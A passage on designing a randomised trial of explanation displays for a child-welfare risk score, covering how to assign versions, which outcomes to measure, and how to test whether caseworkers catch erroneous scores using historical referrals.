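Researchers would also have to choose whether to assign versions to families or to workers. Assigning them to families keeps the groups similar and, as in Larimer County, lets each family keep the same version if someone reports it again. But a worker who learns from one family's bars that old referrals matter a lot will remember this when the next family's screen has no bars. The measured difference between the versions would then be too small. Assigning versions to whole agencies avoids this problem, but ten agencies are too few to balance out local differences.

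The best compromise is probably to assign versions to families and give all workers the same training about the model's inputs. Workers would then learn less from the bars. If the differences between versions still shrank over the months, that would suggest knowledge was spreading. To test the training itself, researchers could vary it between agencies, although the answer would be less certain.

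Hospital visits should be the main outcome, with the formula for combining them registered in advance. Teams could also record a preliminary decision before opening the score and a final one afterwards. This would show whether bars lead teams to change their minds more often, and whether investigators then find more injured children. But this Douglas County procedure may weaken the score's effect, so all versions would have to follow the same steps.

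Live cases are less suitable for testing whether bars help teams catch a wrong score, because nobody should deliberately give a team false information about a child. Researchers could instead use old referrals with known outcomes. They could remove a past placement from some records, recompute the score, and see which version of the screen helps workers notice the error. Workers would also need to review correct records, because a display that made them suspicious of every score would otherwise look like a success.
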